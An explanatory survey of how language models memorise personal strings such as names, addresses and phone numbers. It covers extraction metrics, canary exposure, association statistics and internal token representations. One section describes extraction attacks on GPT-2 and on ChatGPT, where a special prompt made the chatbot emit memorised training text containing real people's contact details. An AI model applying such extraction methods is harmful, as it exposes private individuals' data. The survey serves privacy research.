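# Which personal data strings language models memorise as units, and what predicts extraction risk

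## Personal data in training text and how extraction is measured

Developers train language models, which are programs that assign probabilities to text, on very large collections of writing, mostly gathered from the web. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports that these collections contain millions of instances of personal information, and that many training datasets come with no documentation of it. Given the right opening words, a model can reproduce a stranger's name, street address or phone number exactly as it appeared on a web page or in an email.

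Here, a personal string is a name, postal address, email address, phone number or other identifier of a person, exactly as written in a text. A model has memorised a string verbatim if it can output the string exactly because the string appeared in its training text. Extraction means recovering the string from the model's output. Models reproduce far less text than they train on, so the practical question is which personal strings they memorise and whether anything measurable in the text beforehand predicts this, such as how often a string occurs or how regularly its parts appear together. The answer depends on how one measures extraction, and the measures in use often give different results.

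### Tokens, prediction and decoding

Language models read and predict text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word or a few digits. Take an invented email signature:

> Dana Whitlock, Accounts Payable, Northgate Freight, Tel. 555-0142

To test whether a model has memorised the phone number, an experimenter divides the line into a prefix and a target. The prefix is everything up to and including "Tel.", and it is used to prompt the model. The target is the number, which might be split into the tokens "555", "-", "01" and "42".

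At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole string is the product of these steps, as Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, set out:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model to make the tokens that came next in the training text more probable. A perfect score would require the right next token for every prefix in the training set, which amounts to memorising the text. Large models fall well short of this on average, but they do memorise particular strings.

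Suppose that after the Whitlock prefix a model gives "555" a probability of 0.8, the hyphen 0.99, "01" 0.9 and "42" 0.3. The probability of the full number, 555-0142, is the product of these, about 0.21. With the same prefix, the same model can pass or fail a memorisation test depending on decoding, the rule that turns probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. If "24" has a probability of 0.35 at the last step, greedy decoding always prints the wrong number, 555-0124. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, and prints the right number about once in five attempts. Users can adjust sampling, for instance by restricting it to the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling) or by raising the temperature, which makes the probabilities more even.

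### The Enron emails and the Pile

A model prompted with "Tel." will almost always write something that looks like a phone number, whether or not the number exists. Checking whether the model memorised the number therefore requires access to the training text. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) prompted GPT-J-6B, an openly released model, with a blank email header 5,000 times. Averaged over three runs, the replies contained 374 distinct email addresses that occur in emails from the model's training data, excluding strings that only look like addresses.

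Commercial developers keep their training text secret, so most of the evidence comes from two public collections, the Enron emails and the Pile, which contains them. The Enron emails are several hundred thousand messages between employees of Enron Corporation, which the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released while investigating the company. They include real people's contact details and, in some messages, credit card and social security numbers. The Pile is an 800-gigabyte collection of varied text for training language models. *The Pile* (2021) explains that it includes the Enron emails because its other sources contained hardly any email. Several families of open models were trained on the Pile, including GPT-Neo, the larger GPT-J, and Pythia, a series built for research on scaling and memorisation. With these models, unlike commercial chatbots, an outside researcher can take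 a phone number from an Enron message, count its copies in the training text, and then test whether the model prints it.

The Enron corpus contains one company's emails and is full of quoted replies that repeat the same text. The models studied with it are small by 2026 standards. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) caution in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that extraction rates measured on Enron may not match those for a representative sample of the training data. Figures from this corpus are therefore better for comparing strings or models than for estimating how much personal data a current chatbot would reveal.

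### Completion, extraction and repeated sampling

The most common test has a model finish a passage from its own training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, prompts the model with the first 50 and counts a success only if the model produces the next 50 exactly. Researchers call a string that passes "discoverably memorised". Some studies use 32 tokens on each side, and others use prefixes of up to 500. For the Whitlock signature, the tester would supply the email up to "Tel." and check only the digits.

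This test takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it assumes that the tester has the true prefix, which an attacker usually lacks. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines "extractable memorisation" to include any training string that someone without access to the training set can make the model produce by constructing a prompt. This definition is closer to the risk faced by people whose data is in the training set. But failing to extract a string is weak evidence that it can't be extracted, because no one can try every prompt.

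Nasr and colleagues counted an output as training data only if it had a match of at least 50 tokens, because they had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens between existing training sets and news articles written later. The rule is sound for long passages, but a phone number by itself is only a handful of tokens and would never qualify. Studies of personal strings therefore need a separate lookup for each identifier.

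The two definitions gave different sets of memorised strings for GPT-J. Of 16,647 sequences from the Pile, the model completed 5,010 when prompted with their true prefixes. Prompting with random snippets of Wikipedia recovered 2,417, of which 1,799 were also found by the prefix test. Random prompting missed most of what the prefix test found, even after generating several hundred billion tokens. It also recovered 618 sequences that the prefix test missed, and Nasr and colleagues suspect greedy decoding is the reason the test missed them.

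Hayes and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. If a model produces the target with probability q in one draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. To reach a chance of at least p, one needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

attempts. For the Whitlock number, with q at 0.21, three attempts give a better than even chance and ten give more than 90%. Nobody has to run the attempts, since q is simply the product of the token probabilities and one pass through the model yields it. The measure suits personal strings because an attacker can often check a guess by other means, such as dialling the number. One success in a hundred tries may be enough.

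On 10,000 Enron examples, with 50-token prefixes and targets, the change of measure made a large difference:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Highest rate under repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The greedy test can also overstate what an ordinary user would see. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, repeated sampling needed more than 17 attempts per example before the share of targets with an even chance of appearing matched the greedy rate. The choice of measure can also reverse how models rank. Pythia 1B had a higher extraction rate than the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but a lower rate under repeated sampling at every number of attempts that Hayes and colleagues compared.

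A model can produce a target by chance if it is sampled enough times, so Hayes and colleagues ran the same procedure on emails from a spam collection that the model had not seen. When a target needed a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 queries to count as extractable, 0.3% of the unseen targets qualified, compared with 4.4% of the Enron ones. That is reassuring for 50-token targets but much less so for short ones, which are easier to guess. If the prefix includes a phone number up to "555-", only 10,000 endings are possible, and a model that had memorised nothing and guessed evenly among them would have a 10% chance of producing the right one within 1,054 attempts. Hayes and colleagues did use phone numbers as targets in one experiment, on the effect of repeated copies, but they describe their treatment of personal data as cursory. A prompt may also contain enough of the answer for a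 model to work it out without having memorised it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) controls for such cues.

### Canaries and exposure

Short secrets need a baseline, and Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, built one into the measurement. They put an invented secret, which they call a canary, into the training data. One canary read "The random number is 281265017". After training, they computed the probability that the model gave to this sentence and to every other sentence of the same form, sorted the list, and noted where the true one stood. That position is its rank. Exposure turns the rank into bits:

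exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A four-digit code, for example, has 10,000 possible values. If the model ranks the true code first, the code's exposure is log₂(10,000) − log₂(1), or about 13.29 bits, which is the maximum.

| Rank of the true code | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 |
| 10 | 9.97 |
| 100 | 6.64 |
| 5,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0 |

Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses someone working down the model's list would need. A code absent from the training data is equally likely to land in either half of the list, so chance alone gives an exposure of about 1.

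The nine-digit canary came first out of a billion candidates. By the model's own figures it was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by a single digit. Greedy decoding would still have missed it, because the likeliest digit after "The random number is" was 0 and the canary begins with 2. To show that a high exposure really means a recoverable secret, Carlini and colleagues wrote a search program that follows the most probable branches first instead of committing to one digit at a time. With about a billion candidates, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. (The true maximum is 30. The estimates come from a curve fitted to the scores of sampled candidates, and can overshoot it.)

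Carlini and colleagues then tested secrets that nobody had planted. They trained a separate small model on the mail of each of several Enron employees who had sent at least one credit card or social security number, and measured the exposure of ten such numbers. The search recovered three of them within hours, including a social security number with an exposure of 32 bits. It did not recover a card number with an exposure of 36 bits, because card numbers have far more candidates. Nine digits allow about 2³⁰ possibilities, while they put the space of card numbers at 10¹⁶, or about 2⁵³. Exposure is comparable between strings only when they have the same number of candidates. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a canary study, also points out this dependence.

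That dependence limits the method for personal data. Phone numbers and card numbers have a fixed format, so researchers can list the alternatives. Names and street addresses have no ready-made list, and whoever draws one up partly decides the result. Carlini and colleagues, in their work on GPT-2, also raise the concern that canaries may not behave like text that people wrote, because an experimenter inserts them. Exposure is sensitive enough to detect a small shift towards the true secret even when the model's generated text shows no sign of it, and developers can use it before release. Google applied it to Smart Compose, a sentence-completion feature trained on users' emails. Researchers have since used it beyond language; *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), for example, applies it to models that predict people's movements.

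### Extraction from GPT-2 and from production models

Until 2020 most evidence came from small models or planted secrets. Carlini and colleagues then tried to extract training text from GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of public web text. They generated 600,000 passages and picked out those to which GPT-2 gave a suspiciously high probability compared with another measure, such as the score from a smaller model or a file-compression program. They inspected 1,800 candidates by hand, and OpenAI's check against the training data helped confirm that 604 were memorised.

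Most of the 604 extracted samples were news, log files, licences and other boilerplate. But 46 contained the names of individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. One passage gave a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct. Some of the personal strings were rare, such as the usernames of six people in a chat conversation, which came from a single training document. The count of 604 is a minimum, since nobody read the other 598,200 passages.

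The GPT-2 work also showed that extraction depends heavily on the prompt. The researchers had found 273 of the memorised passages by prompting the model with short snippets of web text. When they supplied the same snippets again, the model did not reliably reproduce any of the passages. When they supplied all the text that had preceded each passage, it reproduced nearly all of them. A model can therefore memorise a personal string but reproduce it only after the right preceding text.

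By 2023 the most widely used models were chatbots, which developers train further to hold a conversation and decline some requests. Under ordinary prompting, only 0.02% of the tokens produced by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) belonged to long passages copied from its training text. Nasr and colleagues found a type of prompt that made it stop conversing and simply continue text. Copied text then appeared about 150 times as often, and $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 distinct memorised examples. They searched 15,000 of the generations for apparent personal data and checked each hit against nine terabytes of web text. They found memorised personal data in 16.9% of the generations, and 85.8% of the generations with suspected personal data contained real personal data.

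The 16.9% figure describes text that the researchers obtained by attack and doesn't measure the share of ordinary conversations that leak someone's details. It does show that the further training hid the personal data without removing it. The usual prefix test would not have revealed this. When Nasr and colleagues gave the chatbot the beginnings of 1,000 passages it had already printed, it completed only 3.5% of them, while a sibling model without the conversational training completed 75%. A low score on the prefix test is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

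OpenAI had three months to respond before the attack became public, but the weakness was not limited to one prompt. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from commercial chatbots. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues still extracted memorised text from four production models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Their tests targeted books, and the amounts extracted varied widely.

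Evidence about personal data in the chatbots of 2026 is mostly anecdotal. Gizmodo (2026), citing reporting by Eileen Guo in MIT Technology Review, describes a software developer in Israel who began receiving customer service calls after Google's Gemini gave out the developer's number. In November, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* described a Spanish engineer who received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months from people looking for pharmacies and other businesses. In such cases, the chatbot may have memorised the number from its training data, found it through a web search, or invented a plausible number that happened to be real. Without the training text or a record of the search, an outsider cannot tell which happened.

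## Statistics that pick out word strings occurring together more than chance

Anyone who has a training text can count the strings in it before training a model. Linguists have counted strings for decades, largely to help write dictionaries, and have devised formulas called association measures to decide which words belong together. They call a combination of words a collocation when it occurs more often than the frequencies of its parts would predict, as "mineral water" and "editor in chief" do. Most full names and street addresses fit this definition too. Association measures are therefore obvious candidates for predicting which personal strings a model memorises, but they give conflicting results for rare strings, and most personal strings are rare.

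### Observed and expected counts

Almost every association measure compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, counted the pairs of adjacent words in 31,777 words of text from the Union Bank of Switzerland. "The" was the first word of 2,552 pairs, "Swiss" was the second word of 221, and 110 pairs were "the Swiss". These counts give a two-by-two table, with the counts expected by chance in brackets.

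| | Second word is "Swiss" | Second word is another | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word is "the" | 110 (17.7) | 2,442 (2,534.3) | 2,552 |
| First word is another | 111 (203.3) | 29,114 (29,021.7) | 29,225 |
| Total | 221 | 31,556 | 31,777 |

In their teaching slides, *Collocations (part 2)*, Baroni and Evert calculate a word pair's expected count by multiplying the row total by the column total and dividing by N, the number of pairs. "The" makes up about 8% of first words in their example, so by chance it would precede about 8% of the 221 occurrences of "Swiss", or 17.7, but it actually precedes 110.

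In the formulas below, O is the observed count and E the expected count. The first four use only the top left cell, where both words are present, and the last adds up all four cells.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency | O | How often does the pair occur? |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | log₂(O / E) | How many times more often than chance does it occur, counted in doublings? |
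| Normalised PMI | log₂(O / E) ÷ −log₂(O / N) | How near does the pair come to the highest PMI possible at its frequency? |
| t-score | (O − E) / √O | How far is the count above chance, relative to its random variation? |
| Log-likelihood ratio, G² | 2 Σ O ln(O / E) | How strong is the evidence that the two words are not independent? |

Church and Hanks introduced PMI to dictionary-making in 1990 with *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, which proposed a version of it as an inexpensive way to find associated words. Until then, psychologists had asked a few thousand people to write down the first word that came to mind after each of 200 others. Church and Hanks instead counted how often one word followed another within a window of five words in news agency text. In 15 million words, "nurses" followed "doctors" 30 times, and the pair scored 10.7. "Doctors" followed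 "a" more often, 41 times, but that pair scored only 0.95 because "a" precedes so many other words.

The choice of window matters for personal strings. In the invented signature from the previous section, five words stand between "Whitlock" and the phone number, so a five-word window misses the link between them. It catches "Tel." next to the number, but "Tel." precedes thousands of other numbers. Church and Hanks also measured how much the distance between two words varied. Whenever "bread" and "butter" occurred close together, they were exactly two words apart, while the distance between "man" and "woman" varied widely. PMI does not measure this variation, even though verbatim memorisation concerns exact wording.

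PMI also measures how much the first word changes the probability of the second. It equals log₂ of P(y | x) / P(y), the probability of the second word after the first divided by its overall probability. A PMI of 10 bits means the second word is about a thousand times more likely after the first than it is overall, though it may still be unlikely if it is extremely rare.

Rare pairs can reach higher PMI scores than common ones. Normalised PMI adjusts for this by dividing a pair's PMI by the highest value it could have, −log₂(O / N). A pair reaches that maximum when neither word ever occurs without the other, so it scores 1 whatever its frequency, while two independent words score 0. IDS Mannheim, a German institute for language research, credits the adjustment to Gerlof Bouma in 2009.

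The t-score addresses a different problem, that a small count may be luck. It divides the surplus over chance by √O because a count of rare events typically varies by about its own square root, so a count of 100 might easily have been 90 or 110. Pairs with little evidence therefore get low scores, and a pair that occurs once can never score above 1.

### Why rare events need a different test

Dunning argued that the usual significance tests fail badly for rare events because they assume counts follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. If a word has about a 1% chance of appearing in a 100-word passage, the normal approximation puts that chance at roughly 3 in 10²³, so a single appearance looks almost impossible. This matters because, according to Dunning, words with a frequency below one in 50,000 make up 20–30% of typical English news reports.

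The log-likelihood ratio (G²) avoids the approximation by comparing two explanations of the same table. In one, the second word is equally likely whether or not the first precedes it. In the other, it has a separate probability in each case. G² grows with how much better the second explanation fits the counts. If the words were independent, G² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Dunning used it to rank pairs rather than as a real test, because words in a text are never independent.

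The counts for three pairs from the bank's text show how far the rankings can diverge:

| Pair | Times together | Expected | PMI | Normalised PMI | t-score | G² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the Swiss | 110 | 17.7 | 2.6 | 0.32 | 8.8 | 270.7 |
| mineral water | 10 | 0.004 | 11.3 | 0.97 | 3.2 | 167.2 |
| poultry farms | 1 | 0.00003 | 15.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 22.7 |

PMI and the chi-squared test, which was the conventional choice at the time, both reverse the order that frequency, the t-score and G² give. Nearly all of the pairs at the top of Dunning's chi-squared ranking occurred only once, including the misprint "sees posibilities", whereas none of the top pairs listed under G² did. Only 11 of the 2,693 pairs in the text were common enough for the chi-squared test to be valid, and all 11 contained the word "the".

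### Two surnames, one seen once and one seen a thousand times

The same conflict appears on a larger scale with names. In a hypothetical corpus of one billion word pairs, the invented name "Orvane Tisselby" occurs once and the invented name "Jemric Haldoway" occurs 1,000 times. None of these first names or surnames occurs anywhere else in the corpus.

For the first pair, the expected count is 1 × 1 / 1,000,000,000, or one billionth, so PMI is log₂ of a billion, about 29.9 bits. For the second pair, the expected count is 1,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000, or 0.001, so PMI is log₂ of a million, about 19.9 bits. In G², the top left cell contributes 2 × ln(10⁹) = 41.4 for the first pair and 2 × 1,000 × ln(10⁶) ≈ 27,600 for the second. The pairs containing neither name add about 2 to the first total and 2,000 to the second.

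| | Orvane Tisselby | Jemric Haldoway |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency | 1 | 1,000 |
| PMI | 29.9 | 19.9 |
| Normalised PMI | 1 | 1 |
| t-score | 1 | 31.6 |
| G² | 43 | 29,600 |

PMI scores the name in the newsletter as the stronger unit. When two words occur only together, PMI reduces to log₂(N / O), so it falls by one bit each time the pair's count, O, doubles, and a thousandfold increase lowers it by about ten bits. Normalised PMI removes this penalty but gives both names the same score. Raw frequency, the t-score and G² all score the repeated name higher.

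These scores lead to different predictions about which names models memorise. If PMI tracked what models store, people whose names appear once would be at greater risk than people whose names appear a thousand times, whereas if G² or frequency did, the risk would lie mainly with names that recur. Extraction experiments that vary the number of copies can test these predictions. GPT-2 reproduced six usernames from a single training document, so a string confined to one document isn't automatically safe, but this doesn't show that rarity makes a string easier to extract.

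PMI can also give rare pairs high scores when the words have no real association. *Surprisingly large MI scores* (Evert, 2009), a mailing-list post, describes informal simulations that paired words at random, with a few very common words and many rare ones, as in real text. A considerable share of these meaningless pairs had a PMI of 10 or more. Among pairs that occurred more than five times, the highest score was 4. No measure in the table could distinguish Orvane Tisselby from two adjacent misprints that occur nowhere else, because their counts would be identical.

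Real first names are usually common, which changes the comparison. Suppose both people are called Dana, a name that occurs 100,000 times in the corpus, and their surnames still occur only after "Dana".

| | Dana Tisselby | Dana Haldoway |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency | 1 | 1,000 |
| PMI | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Normalised PMI | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| t-score | 1 | 31.6 |
| G² | 18 | 18,400 |
| Share of "Dana" followed by this surname | 0.001% | 1% |

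PMI is now equal for the two names, and normalised PMI favours the repeated one. The last row matters most for extraction, since a model prompted with "Dana" has to predict the next word. Haldoway is a thousand times more likely than Tisselby to be the right continuation, but PMI doesn't reflect this difference. With the invented first names, each person's surname always followed the first name, so any difference in extraction would have to come from how much a model learns from one occurrence compared with a thousand.

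### How the measures compare with human judgement

In *Methods for the Qualitative Evaluation of Lexical Association Measures*, Evert and Krenn tested association measures on adjective–noun pairs from German legal texts. Two annotators marked the collocations, or typical combinations, which included idioms, legal terms and proper names such as "Rotes Kreuz" (Red Cross). Evert and Krenn then ranked the pairs by each measure and counted how many of the top candidates the annotators had marked. Of the pairs that occurred at least twice, 15.84% were collocations, so choosing at random would be right about that often.

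| Measure | Correct in a short list of top pairs | Correct in a longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood ratio | 65% | 42.8% |
| t-score | 57% | 42.0% |
| Raw frequency | 51% | 41.2% |
| Chi-squared | 36% | 34.0% |
| PMI | 23% | 23.0% |

PMI did little better than chance, and on the longer list plain counting nearly matched the best statistics. The ranking of the measures also depended on the material. For preposition-noun-verb combinations, the t-score did best, and raw frequency was at least comparable to the log-likelihood ratio. In *You Can’t Beat Frequency (Unless You Use Linguistic Knowledge)*, Wermter and Hahn tested whether elaborate statistics find collocations and technical terms better than simple counts do, and found hardly any advantage. A claim that association predicts extraction therefore needs a comparison with raw frequency as well as with chance, because a measure that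 rises with frequency can predict extraction only because frequency does.

The measures performed poorly on rare combinations, which matter most for personal data. Of the adjective–noun pairs, 58% occurred only once. In a random sample of 965 of these, the annotators found 31 collocations, or 3.2%. Evert and Krenn estimated that up to 4,200 of the German preposition–noun–verb combinations that occurred once or twice might be genuine collocations, more than four times the number among the more frequent combinations. They ranked these rare combinations by each measure and checked a sample of the top 10,000. No measure, including G², found a substantial number of the genuine collocations, which led them to question G²'s reputation for handling rare data well.

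PMI becomes unstable at small counts, so the usual remedy is to drop rare pairs. Church and Hanks ignored any pair that occurred five times or fewer. A dictionary editor loses little by this, since a phrase seen twice rarely deserves an entry. In a privacy study, it excludes many of the people at issue, whose phone number or home address may appear on only one or two web pages. A high PMI for such a rare string is weak evidence of anything, but a model trained on those pages still processes the string and may learn from it.

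### Longer strings and the postal address

Names have two or three words, but an address has five or more, and how to extend these measures beyond pairs is less settled. *Using Fisher’s Exact Test to Evaluate Association Measures for N-grams* (2021) adapts Fisher's exact test, which many researchers consider the most accurate for pairs, to examine whether longer sequences occur more often than expected by chance. It also notes that the linguist Douglas Biber had argued strongly against using measures such as PMI to select interesting sequences.

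The simplest extension divides the probability of the whole string by the product of the probabilities of its words. Evert points out that a long sequence is so unlikely to occur by chance that one or two appearances can give it a very high score. In *PMI-Masking*, Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2020) found that a string can also score highly just because two of its words are closely tied. In a collection of Wikipedia articles and books, "Kuala Lumpur is" ranked about 43,000th among three-word strings by this formula, while "editor in chief" ranked about 210,000th. "Kuala" and "Lumpur" occur together so consistently that the string scores highly whatever word follows them.

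Their correction considers every way of cutting the string into consecutive pieces. For each division, one compares the probability of the whole string with the product of the probabilities of the pieces, and then keeps the lowest result:

PMIₙ(string) = minimum over all divisions of log [ p(string) / product of p(pieces) ]

The score therefore depends on the split that leaves the two least related parts. "Kuala Lumpur is" fell to about 1,600,000th place because "Kuala Lumpur" and "is" are nearly unrelated. "Editor in chief" has no such split and rose to about 33,000th.

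Levine and colleagues needed this measure to train BERT, a language model that learns by guessing words hidden in a text. If training hides only "igen" in "eigenvalue", the model can fill the gap from the letters around it without learning anything from the rest of the sentence. Hiding a whole collocation prevents this. Models trained this way matched the performance of earlier methods in about half the training time. The result suggests that statistical units affect what a model learns. However, the tests measured reading comprehension and did not directly measure whether a model memorises a collocation verbatim, and BERT fills gaps instead of continuing a text.

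Consider an invented home address, "12 Quarry Lane, Port Ellery", which occurs once in a billion words. Let "12" occur a million times, "Quarry" 10,000 times, "Lane" and "Port" 100,000 times each, and "Ellery" 1,000 times, always after "Port". "Quarry Lane" also occurs 1,000 times, in many towns. The street and town together occur 20 times, and "12 Quarry Lane" occurs 10 times. Four of the 15 possible divisions give these scores:

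| Division of the address | Times more often than chance | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 / Quarry / Lane / Port / Ellery | 10¹³ | 43.2 |
| 12 / Quarry Lane / Port Ellery | 10⁶ | 19.9 |
| 12 Quarry Lane / Port Ellery | 10⁵ | 16.6 |
| 12 / Quarry Lane Port Ellery | 50 | 5.6 |

The simple formula uses the first row and gives 43.2 bits to an address that appears once. More than half of that, 23.3 bits, comes from the ties within "Quarry Lane" and within "Port Ellery", which have nothing to do with who lives at number 12. The corrected score is 5.6 bits, the lowest of all 15. The weakest link is between the house number and the rest of the address, and the number is the part that picks out a household. The street and town without the number score 14.3 bits, so by this measure they form a much stronger unit than the full address.

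Repetition can raise the corrected score only up to a limit. The address can't occur more often than its street and town, so its score can't exceed −log₂ of the probability of "12". If "12" makes up one word in a thousand, the limit is about 10 bits, even for an address that a company prints in the footer of every email. An address that begins with an unusual house name has a much higher limit. The score therefore depends partly on how common the number is elsewhere in the corpus, which has no obvious connection with how well a model has memorised the address.

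The results also depend on what the analyst counts as a word. The phone number 555-0142 could count as one word, while a model might process it as four tokens, each common in other numbers. Levine and colleagues included only strings of two to five words that occurred more than ten times, so the home address on Quarry Lane would not have been on their list.

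## What it means for a model to store a string as a unit

PMI, G² and the other association measures describe a training text, and a model trained on that text doesn't necessarily treat the same strings as units. "Unit" also has at least four meanings here. A string can be a single token in the model's vocabulary, or its parts can be strongly associated in the corpus. The model can represent the string internally as one item, much as a reader takes "Star Wars" for a film title without thinking of stars. Finally, the model can output either the whole string or none of it. Extraction tests measure only the output, so a string that is a unit in another sense isn't necessarily at risk.

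Whether a string counts as stored as a unit depends on which meaning of the phrase you use. The rare name below is the invented one from the previous section, and the percentages are for a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

| String | One token? | Associated in the corpus? | One internal representation? | Comes out whole? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous name (Neil Young) | No | Yes | Usually | Likely, after a suitable prompt |
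| Rare name (Orvane Tisselby) | No | Strongly by PMI, weakly by G² | Probably not | Unlikely, unless the prompt contains it |
| Email address | No | Depends on what counts as a word | Not tested | 19.6% of a checked sample |
| Phone number | No | Depends on what counts as a word | Not tested | 3.3% of a checked sample |

### Names in the tokeniser's vocabulary

Most tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, use byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single characters, joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. It generally doesn't join tokens across word boundaries, so a full name usually can't become one token, however often it occurs.

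A model can store a first name as a single token. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) examined nearly half a million first names in 12 tokenisers. Names one standard deviation higher in log frequency had 2.94 times the odds of being a single token in at least one of the tokenisers, while names one standard deviation longer had roughly half the odds. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) counted how often 608 first names appeared in Wikipedia and a collection of books, and also found that single-token names were mostly the more frequent ones.

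A string can have its own token without the model having memorised anything about a person. The token for "Dana" represents the name of every Dana in the corpus. Developers tend to build the tokeniser separately, from a smaller dataset, so its vocabulary can include tokens that rarely or never appear in the model's training data. Such tokens can make a model produce garbled text when they appear in a prompt, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents methods for finding them.

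Vocabulary size may still affect memorisation. Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021), in *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers*, trained small models on the same text tokenised with vocabularies of about 600 to 20,000 tokens. In one test they gave sentence pairs random labels, which a model can get right only by memorising them. A one-layer model fitted about 87% of the labels with the smallest vocabulary and more than 98% with the largest. With larger vocabularies, it was also easier to tell which examples a model had trained on, and language models reproduced more of the answers to questions from their training data. The effect remained when the number of parameters was kept roughly constant.

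Kharitonov and colleagues attribute this to length, because a larger vocabulary turns the same text into fewer tokens. They ruled out the removal of redundancy in natural language as the cause, because the effect also appeared with random strings of zeros and ones. They also ruled out vocabulary size alone, because memorisation at first got worse when they enlarged the vocabulary without shortening the text, by randomly replacing each token with one of two synonyms such as "cat1" and "cat2".

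*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, still lists vocabulary size among the factors that increase memorisation. However, the experiments didn't test phone numbers or addresses, and current vocabularies are much larger. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Splitting a string into fewer tokens also doesn't make it easier to guess. The chance of guessing four random digits is one in 10,000 whether they form one token or four. If larger vocabularies put phone numbers at greater risk, it must be because models learn shorter sequences more easily.

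### Token erasure and internal units

Llama 2's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into the tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of them has a meaning related to the word, so the model has to combine them somewhere in its stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result.

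Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, looked for traces of this combining in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. For every layer, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take the vector at one position as input. Separate probes predict the token at that position, the next token, and the tokens one, two and three places back. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens sampled from the Pile, then applied them to the subjects of factual statements such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They used only statements that the model completed correctly, which left 5,063 for Llama-2-7b.

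For most tokens, the probes could still identify the current and preceding tokens many layers into the model. At the last token of a name, their accuracy fell sharply within the first few layers. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon fail to recover either "Wars" or the preceding "Star" from the vector at "Wars", but their accuracy does not fall this way at "Star". Feucht and colleagues call this drop erasure, and interpret it as a by-product of the model replacing the pieces with a representation of the whole. They found the same pattern for named entities in Wikipedia articles and for ordinary multi-token words.

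They also tried to use erasure to list the units in a model. Their score is high when information about the tokens inside a string disappears between layers 1 and 9, and falls when information about tokens outside the string disappears as well. In 500 Wikipedia articles, it picked out about 1,800 strings for Llama-2-7b, including "North Dakota" and "Czech Republic". Of these strings, 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities, compared with only 5% for Llama-3-8b. The Llama-2-7b list contained only about 1.6% of all the multi-token words and named entities in the articles, so a name's absence from such a list is very weak evidence that the model doesn't treat it as a unit.

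The experiments left out most personal data. Feucht and colleagues tested entities the models knew, and say that names of people who aren't famous remain an open question. In the Wikipedia test, they excluded dates, sums of money and other numerical entities because they thought models might combine digits differently.

Other experiments test whether a model can recover the pieces from the combined vector. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took the vector at the last token of a word and inserted it into a prompt asking the model to repeat the word. Llama-2-7b regenerated 77.4% of multi-token words from at least one layer. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found that twelve models combine the pieces mostly in their early layers, and that success depends on where the word is split. Llama-2-7b handled "ad" + "vanced" almost like the intact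 word, but after "advance" + "d" it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Their method requires words that also exist as single tokens, so it can't be used to test a rare surname.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, come closest to comparing famous and rare names. They took the vector at the last token of a name in a standard collection of labelled text, then trained a short artificial prompt to make the model write out the full name from that vector alone. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. When they replaced the names with random sequences of three tokens, the best model reproduced 9%, so the ability is largely specific to names.

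How often a name occurred in the Pile mattered more than how many tokens it had. The last vector was enough to retrieve the whole name if the name was frequent, almost as if it were in the vocabulary, but generally not if it was less common. When Morand and colleagues also let the model see the original sentence, the best result rose to 93%, because the model could copy the name. A model can therefore reproduce a rare name perfectly without having stored it.

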